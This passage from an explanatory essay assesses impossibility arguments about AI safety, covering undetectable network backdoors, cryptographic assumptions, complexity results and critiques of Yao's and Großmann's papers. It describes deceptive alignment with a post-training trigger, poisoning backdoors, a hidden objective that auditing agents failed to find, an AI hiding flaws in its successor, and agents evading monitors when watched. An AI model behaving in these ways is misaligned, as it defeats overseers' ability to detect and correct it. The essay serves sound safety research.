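The researchers had also hoped that reasoning from structure would always beat sampling, at least slightly. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked with the program Lean. The counterexample does not contradict the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only slight evidence against that principle. They had spent about a person-year on the stronger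 conjecture.

### Could ordinary training hide something this well?

Everything so far that supports impossibility involves a person who hides something on purpose. ARC studies backdoors partly because an AI system might behave well during training to get a chance to misbehave later. The trigger would be some sign that training was over. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* presents this as a limited comparison.

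Training adjusts billions of weights to make a network look good to the people who judge it, and this pressure might also favour hiding faults. The *Mike's-Eye View* post argues that if the weights ended up as well disguised as an obfuscated program, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's researchers would therefore record each piece of structure as it appears during training, which they hope would take no more computation than the training itself. An AI system that helped to build its successor could also deliberately hide something in it, as the bank's dishonest supplier could.

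Training changes a network in small steps, each of which usually improves it a little, so it is good at solving problems where partial progress helps. An almost correct cryptographic disguise brings no improvement, so there is no obvious series of small improvements that leads to a working one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a version of this for attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and training teaches the network that rule from 10,000 labelled examples. A defender who has 10,000 such examples can run the same training program and get a close copy of the rule. If the rule is too well hidden for anyone to learn from examples, the network cannot learn it either.

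Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically strong.

The defender in this proof needs correctly labelled examples of triggers, which may be very hard to get. Recovering the rule is also different from finding a trigger. Someone can know that a safe opens for the two prime factors of a published number and still be unable to open it. Kaneko also excludes attackers who set the weights directly or control the randomness of training, the cases Goldwasser and colleagues cover.

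We have no good evidence that ordinary training hides a network's workings as securely as cryptography could, and some reason to think it rarely would. ARC grants in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that a contrived example of two mechanisms nobody can tell apart might interest only theorists. But a network could defeat today's inspectors with a much weaker disguise. Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model without using cryptography, and AI agents without access to the training data usually failed to find it.

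### What if the cryptography fails?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers believe they do mainly because many people have tried and failed to reverse the best candidates. If every such function turned out to be easy to reverse, the theorems about hidden backdoors would no longer apply, and most encryption would fail too.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

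The backdoor theorem for all networks needs only one secure signature method, and any one-way function is enough to build one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, but a weakness in one method does not rule out one-way functions.

The theorem about inspectors who see every weight relies on lattices for one of its two kinds of network. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in very many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find a short step between two points. Several post-quantum standards also rely on lattices, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced presumably do not extend to them.

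Anthropic had separately published results about lattices in November. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, these include a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack matters in theory, but it would take far more computation than older attacks to break the current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its results strengthen the case that those lattices are secure. The backdoor theorem uses arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not undermine it. For the other kind of network, the theorem assumes that it is hard to find a large clique planted in a random network of acquaintances. None of these announcements mentions that problem.

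The assumption behind obfuscation is less secure. The 2021 method assumes that several problems are hard to solve, including one about a special type of elliptic curve. Older systems that protect the internet also use elliptic curves, and since the companies have not named the algorithms they weakened, the public cannot tell whether this problem is affected. If it is, the result about logic circuits would lose its best-known support, though another method of obfuscation could restore it.

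## How to tell a sound impossibility argument from an unsound one

Arguments that something is impossible tend to go wrong in a few recurring ways, whether they are about translation, program checkers or neural networks. Six questions catch most of the mistakes:

1. Is the result about this system or about all systems? Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for every program, but engineers still proved seL4 correct.
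2. Does it rule out only exact answers, or useful approximations too? No known method always finds the shortest route through a list of cities quickly, but programs find routes that are very nearly the shortest.
3. Would the same proof rule out something people have already done? The proof that machines cannot feasibly learn human-like behaviour would also stop them learning to label photographs.
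4. Has somebody proved that the task is hard, do specialists assume it, or has nobody managed the task yet? In 1960, nobody had managed good automatic translation.
5. Who chose the system: an adversary, a training program, or a designer who could have picked an easier one? A dishonest supplier can build in an undetectable backdoor, while the seL4 team kept its kernel small to make a proof possible.
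6. Does the argument treat "no guarantee" as "no knowledge"? Nobody can guarantee a dry Saturday, but a forecast is still useful.

Approximations do not always help. In one kind of SAT problem, every clause has three alternatives, each about a different variable. If we set every variable by tossing a coin, we satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight settings of three variables makes a given clause false. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can always do noticeably better, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once, unless every NP problem has a fast method. A theorem like Håstad's therefore gives a sceptic a stronger case than NP-completeness alone.

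### Proved limits and assumed limits

For thousands of years, people assumed that the method children learn at school was the fastest way to multiply large numbers. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* describes how Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960. He noticed that multiplying two-digit numbers takes only three small multiplications instead of four. To multiply 23 by 41, we work out 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. The number of tens is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the result is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Applying the same trick repeatedly to million-digit numbers takes about three billion small multiplications instead of a trillion.

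Later methods needed only about n log n steps for numbers with n digits. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, who helped to find the first method that fast, writes that specialists widely believed nobody could do better. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that does, found by one of its models. Within two months, AI systems had also settled several other old questions about how much computation a task needs:

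| Task | What specialists thought | What AI systems proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | About n log n steps are necessary | Slightly fewer are enough |
| Split a signal of n samples into its frequencies (the Fourier transform) | Nobody knew whether n log n steps were necessary | About n√(log n) are necessary, and hardly more are enough |
| Multiply two n × n tables of numbers (matrices) | Many expected about n<sup>2</sup> steps to be enough | About n<sup>2.25</sup> are necessary and enough |
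| Solve SAT problems with three alternatives per clause | The time grows exponentially with the number of variables | It grows more slowly than that |
| Compute the permanent of an n × n table | No fixed power of n is enough | They were right |

So specialists had been too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n<sup>2</sup> is 100 million and n<sup>2.25</sup> is a billion. If we ignore constant factors, the task therefore takes about ten times as many steps as many people had hoped.

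The work on matrices also shows the difference between a limit on one method and a limit on all methods. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, three mathematicians showed in the autumn that a certain kind of argument could never get below n<sup>2.25</sup>, but a different kind might still have done so. The proof that OpenAI released in November covers every method built from ordinary arithmetic.

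Earlier proofs about the Fourier transform had a similar gap. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that n log n steps are necessary, but only for methods that never multiply by a constant larger than one. The faster method does multiply by larger constants, so it does not contradict the theorem.

The SAT result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other hardness results assume. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October, and the method in Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions. But this does not make NP-hard problems easy. If the running time grew like 2<sup>√n</sup>, it would grow more slowly than exponentially, but a problem with 10,000 variables would still take 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, steps. A method that took n<sup>3</sup> steps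 would need a trillion.

The permanent resembles the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are quick to compute, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents are not. His conjecture is an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP, the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day in November.

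Aaronson, a complexity theorist, assigns a probability to P ≠ NP. His confidence in it fell from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, then rose to 96% after the proof of Valiant's conjecture. An argument that rests on P ≠ NP therefore has a very good premise, but a less certain one than a proven theorem.

### Two existing classifications

Guerzhoy's taxonomy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the obstacle they describe. According to these arguments, human-level use of language might be:

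- impossible for any computer, as in Penrose's argument from Gödel;
- possible, but far too slow;
- impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data;
- beyond what this type of model can represent; or
- not a computation at all.

For the first two obstacles, Guerzhoy separates claims that the obstacle exists from claims that it may exist, because a definite claim needs a proof. For example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking requires people to work out which of their beliefs an event affects, and that this is intractable in general. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim that the obstacle may exist, because Fodor did not claim that people always solve the problem exactly.

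The taxonomy shows what an argument would have to prove, but arguments of the same type can differ greatly in strength. Minsky and Papert proved their theorems about what single-layer networks can represent. Critics who compare chatbots with n-gram models also make a claim about what a model can represent. An n-gram model chooses each word by looking at a fixed number of earlier words, so it cannot add very long numbers, where the digits it needs lie too far back. But the comparison is only an analogy until somebody shows that chatbots have the same weakness.

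Guerzhoy also asks whether sceptics may assume P ≠ NP. A physical process on Earth produced people, who use language. If producing language users is an intractable problem, he argues, then either P = NP or something astronomically unlikely happened here, and he finds P = NP easier to believe. But evolution had to solve only one case of the problem, and that case need not have been hard. People's existence is therefore good evidence that a physical process can feasibly produce a language user, but it is little evidence about whether P = NP.

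Brcic and Yampolskiy sort more than 40 results by mechanism. Some results come from self-reference, like the program Contrary. Others arise because finite data fits many rules, different causes can produce identical data, no option is best in every respect, or a computation would take too long.

The "no free lunch" theorems show why it matters whether a result holds for every system or only on average. They state that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible prediction problems. For instance, if every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, any way of guessing the next digit is right half the time on average. But hardly any of these sequences have a pattern, while the data people care about usually has one, so some methods work much better than others in practice.

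The survey also records whether each result has a proof. These are its marks for some claims that often appear in arguments about AI:

| Claim | Mark | Condition given in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can contain a superintelligence | Proved | None |
| Nobody can predict a superhuman AI | Proved, but not rigorously | Depends on the definition of "superhuman" |
| Nobody can control AI | Proved, but not rigorously | Only "under degenerate conditions" |
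| Nobody can fully explain an AI's decisions | Not proved | Treats an explanation as a proof |
| Nobody can fully comprehend an AI | One version proved, another not | The proved version treats comprehension as producing a proof |

Brcic and Yampolskiy mark whether each result is proved, and the results sound far stronger when writers quote their names without the marks. Even a "proved" mark only means that a theorem exists. For example, Alfonseca and colleagues proved a theorem about containment, but it only rules out a single test that works for all programs.

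### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that machine learning can never produce a safe and highly capable AI. Its central argument is that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour. To train a safe system, they would need examples that cover every rule, and they could not produce those examples without first having the list.

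The same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to write grammatical English, since nobody has listed all the rules of English. Chatbots learned it from examples, which people can provide because they can follow a rule, and recognise when somebody breaks it, without being able to state it. Yao is right that examples alone cannot guarantee good behaviour in every new situation, but his conclusion that perfect safety is "logically impossible" is a much stronger claim.

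He supports this with five "pillars of impossibility". One is a proof that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a SAT problem has no solution. The proof takes any logical formula and builds a system that misbehaves exactly when the formula is false. This is a valid result about exact answers.

Yao then extends it to systems that may make a few mistakes, and says that critical systems need an error rate below one in a billion. But his proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2<sup>m</sup>. If m is 29, a limit of one in a billion is inside that range, but there are only about 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. If m is 30 or more, the proof doesn't cover that limit. Yao writes that such limits become intractable for any sufficiently complex system, but the range of error rates his proof covers shrinks as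 systems grow.

Testers can use random samples to check error rates like this. If a system handles three billion random inputs without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below one in a billion. This result does not cover attacks, because attackers do not choose inputs at random.

The argument also relies on the unsupported claim that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, so that training will practically never hit one. In the proof, a network is safe if its safety margin is at least some number ε, and the margin changes smoothly as the weights change. A network with a margin of 2ε therefore stays safe after any small enough change to its weights, which means it is surrounded by a region of safe networks with nonzero volume. Yao's theorems about training paths and about learning from limited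 data assume that the safe set has zero volume, so they are unsupported too.

Yao also tested 50,000 random policies, and 186 of them (0.372%) met a looser standard of safety. If policies meeting this standard had zero volume, we would expect none. Yao reasonably presents the figure as evidence that safe policies are rare, but a rare policy can still be easy to find. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 65,536 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. In his example, the only safe rule is the one that always gives the harmless answer, and a programmer could write it in one line.

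The remaining pillars are less mathematical. Yao argues that a system needs more than a million real-world samples to learn about a one-in-a-million disaster. But engineers often use their knowledge of the parts to work out how a disaster could happen, and pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators.

He also argues that the world's safety rules contain more information than any network can hold, but he does not estimate either quantity. US federal regulations run to about 100 million words, which is less than a gigabyte, while the largest models take up terabytes. Unwritten customs would add an unknown amount to the size of the rules.

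The last premise is that training for capability generally works against safety, because capability comes from broad patterns and safety from sharp exceptions. This may sometimes be true, but it is a hypothesis that needs experimental testing. A more capable model may also be better at recognising a dangerous request.

Yao anticipates the objection that his results concern the worst case. He replies that a capable AI with bad goals will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so that every use becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to want safeguards that work on every input, but the coNP result is about the systems that are hardest to check, not the inputs on which a given system behaves worst. Even if an intelligent attacker picks the worst input for the drug dispenser in the earlier example, the judge that limits its doses will still be easy to verify. Yao's reply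 does work if the AI can also shape the system that people are trying to check, for example by helping to build its successor.

He also treats every error as a catastrophe when he estimates how often disasters will happen. He calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, will cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. But by his own definitions, an error is any output that does some harm, and a catastrophe is harm above a critical level.

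Yao ends by saying that developers can limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk that nobody can rule out, or find ways to build systems that are safe by design. This is sensible advice, and people can follow it without accepting any of the five pillars. But the last option can only work if safety is possible.

### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where people can define it, and that solving it would not be enough to prevent harm.

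Großmann's argument that alignment is not well defined does not depend on complexity. It resembles Parnas's point that nobody could specify the missile shield. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system invents the transformer in the year 2000, and its makers are pleased. If transformers later did great damage, people who judge by results would then have to call the system misaligned. He therefore thinks people should judge a system against a target fixed in advance, but he doubts that human values can supply one.

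This is a fair criticism of loose talk about "human values", but people often make progress towards badly defined goals. Doctors treat patients without an agreed definition of health. Großmann accepts that conflicting goals do not stop people from building useful systems.

To support the claim that alignment is not solvable, he cites several hardness theorems, including Yao's coNP result from "The Alignment Trap". He is careful to describe that result as applying to certain settings and a strict safety requirement, and he leaves out the claim about zero volume. He also states that these theorems are "general worst-case results" and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify, which many authors who use such theorems omit.

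Großmann then argues that worst-case results are still the right ones to use, because he is asking about general guarantees. But "general" can describe a guarantee that covers every situation one system might meet, or a method that works for every system. The theorems rule out fast methods that work for every system. Developers need a guarantee that covers every situation for the system they are about to release, and the proof of seL4 is a guarantee of that kind. Nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a chatbot, but the theorems do not show that it is impossible.

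Großmann cites two kinds of evidence about monitoring. Some of it is mathematical and concerns models built to defeat filters. The rest describes how current monitors perform. In one study, detectors did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate an AI agent's context. In another, monitoring worked less well when agents knew they were being watched. Developers should take these results seriously, but they show only what today's monitors miss, which doesn't establish the claim in his heading that monitoring "cannot" reliably detect harm.

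He has a better answer to people who say that approximate alignment is good enough. Even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times a day, and one failure may spread, for instance if an AI system copies itself. So a very low failure rate may still be too high, depending on whether the harm is that of ten rude answers a day or ten attacks on power stations. The argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and better verification would weaken it only by making failures rarer or less harmful.

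To support the claim that alignment would not be enough, he describes a study of software that sends police to areas with a lot of recorded crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one happens to start with slightly more recorded crime. The software sends more officers there, they record more crime, and the software then sends even more officers. Even if the records are accurate wherever officers go, the software's estimates of crime in the two districts drift further from the truth.

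Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that well-behaved systems may behave badly together. He admits that none of the experiments he cites shows that the separate agents were perfectly aligned. Some properties do carry over to a group. If each of a hundred trading programs can sell at most 0.01% of a company's shares in a day, together they can sell at most 1%. Designers can sometimes choose limits that add up like this, but nobody knows how to do it for something like public trust.

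He finally concludes that AI safety needs continuous work and that no single certificate will settle it. The evidence supports this well, but it supports the "not solvable" in the title only if "solved" means guaranteeing good behaviour in every possible situation.

### Why past failures prove little

The many famous claims of impossibility that turned out to be wrong are a poor reason to dismiss new ones, because wrong claims are more likely to be remembered. People remember a failed prediction because somebody eventually did the thing, which makes a good story, while a correct prediction produces no event to report.

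Suppose critics make 100 claims that something is impossible, and 60 of them are right. Writers later retell 30 of the 40 wrong claims but only three of the 60 right ones. Their readers will see 33 claims, of which 30, or about 91%, were wrong, even though most of the original 100 were right.

Some correct claims of impossibility are easy to overlook because everybody now accepts them. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or supposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. Mathematicians only later proved the geometry problems unsolvable, two of them in 1837 and squaring the circle in 1882.

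Collections of theorems have the opposite bias, because they mostly contain claims that survived. A fairer count would start with all the predictions from a given year, such as Dreyfus's 1965 claims about which tasks were out of reach, and follow each one. It would also need a deadline, since a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong but rarely proved right.

The six questions have limits. They can show that an argument is bad, but a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The mistakes in "The Alignment Trap", for example, do not show that anybody can make a highly capable AI safe. Comparing a task with things people have already done can mislead if the tasks differ in size, which is roughly how van Rooij and colleagues defend their theorem against examples of successful AI. The answers can also change over time. If an AI system starts to help design its successors, a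 network that ordinary training would have produced may instead be the work of an adversary.

### Possible, but perhaps not in time

Someone can refute an impossibility claim without doing the task. The new methods for SAT are an extreme example. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best method does better than trying every setting of the variables only for problems with at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so on any problem that fits in a computer, the method tries every setting.

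The new method for multiplying numbers saves almost nothing either. It divides the number of steps by log n raised to the power 2<sup>−182</sup>, which is practically 1 for any number anyone will write down. Harvey still calls it an enormous advance in theory. The Fourier transform could be sped up more, but Maier calculates that the gain with a million samples would be at most about fivefold, before counting the overhead that the theory ignores. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use the first of these faster Fourier methods soon, though he thinks the ideas behind such results will eventually be useful in practice.

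Engineering has similar gaps between what is possible and what has been built. No law of physics forbids a fusion power station, and researchers have tried to build one since the 1950s, but none yet sells electricity. Simon was right that a computer could become world chess champion, but it happened thirty years later than he predicted.

Delays like these matter more for safety than for chess. If companies release a dangerous system in 2030 and researchers learn how to verify it only in 2045, the method will come too late to inform the release. People who plan to rely on verification or interpretability therefore need evidence about how quickly these methods are progressing, as well as whether they are possible. Verifying the aircraft networks has become far faster since 2017, but verifiers still fail on many questions about small transformers.
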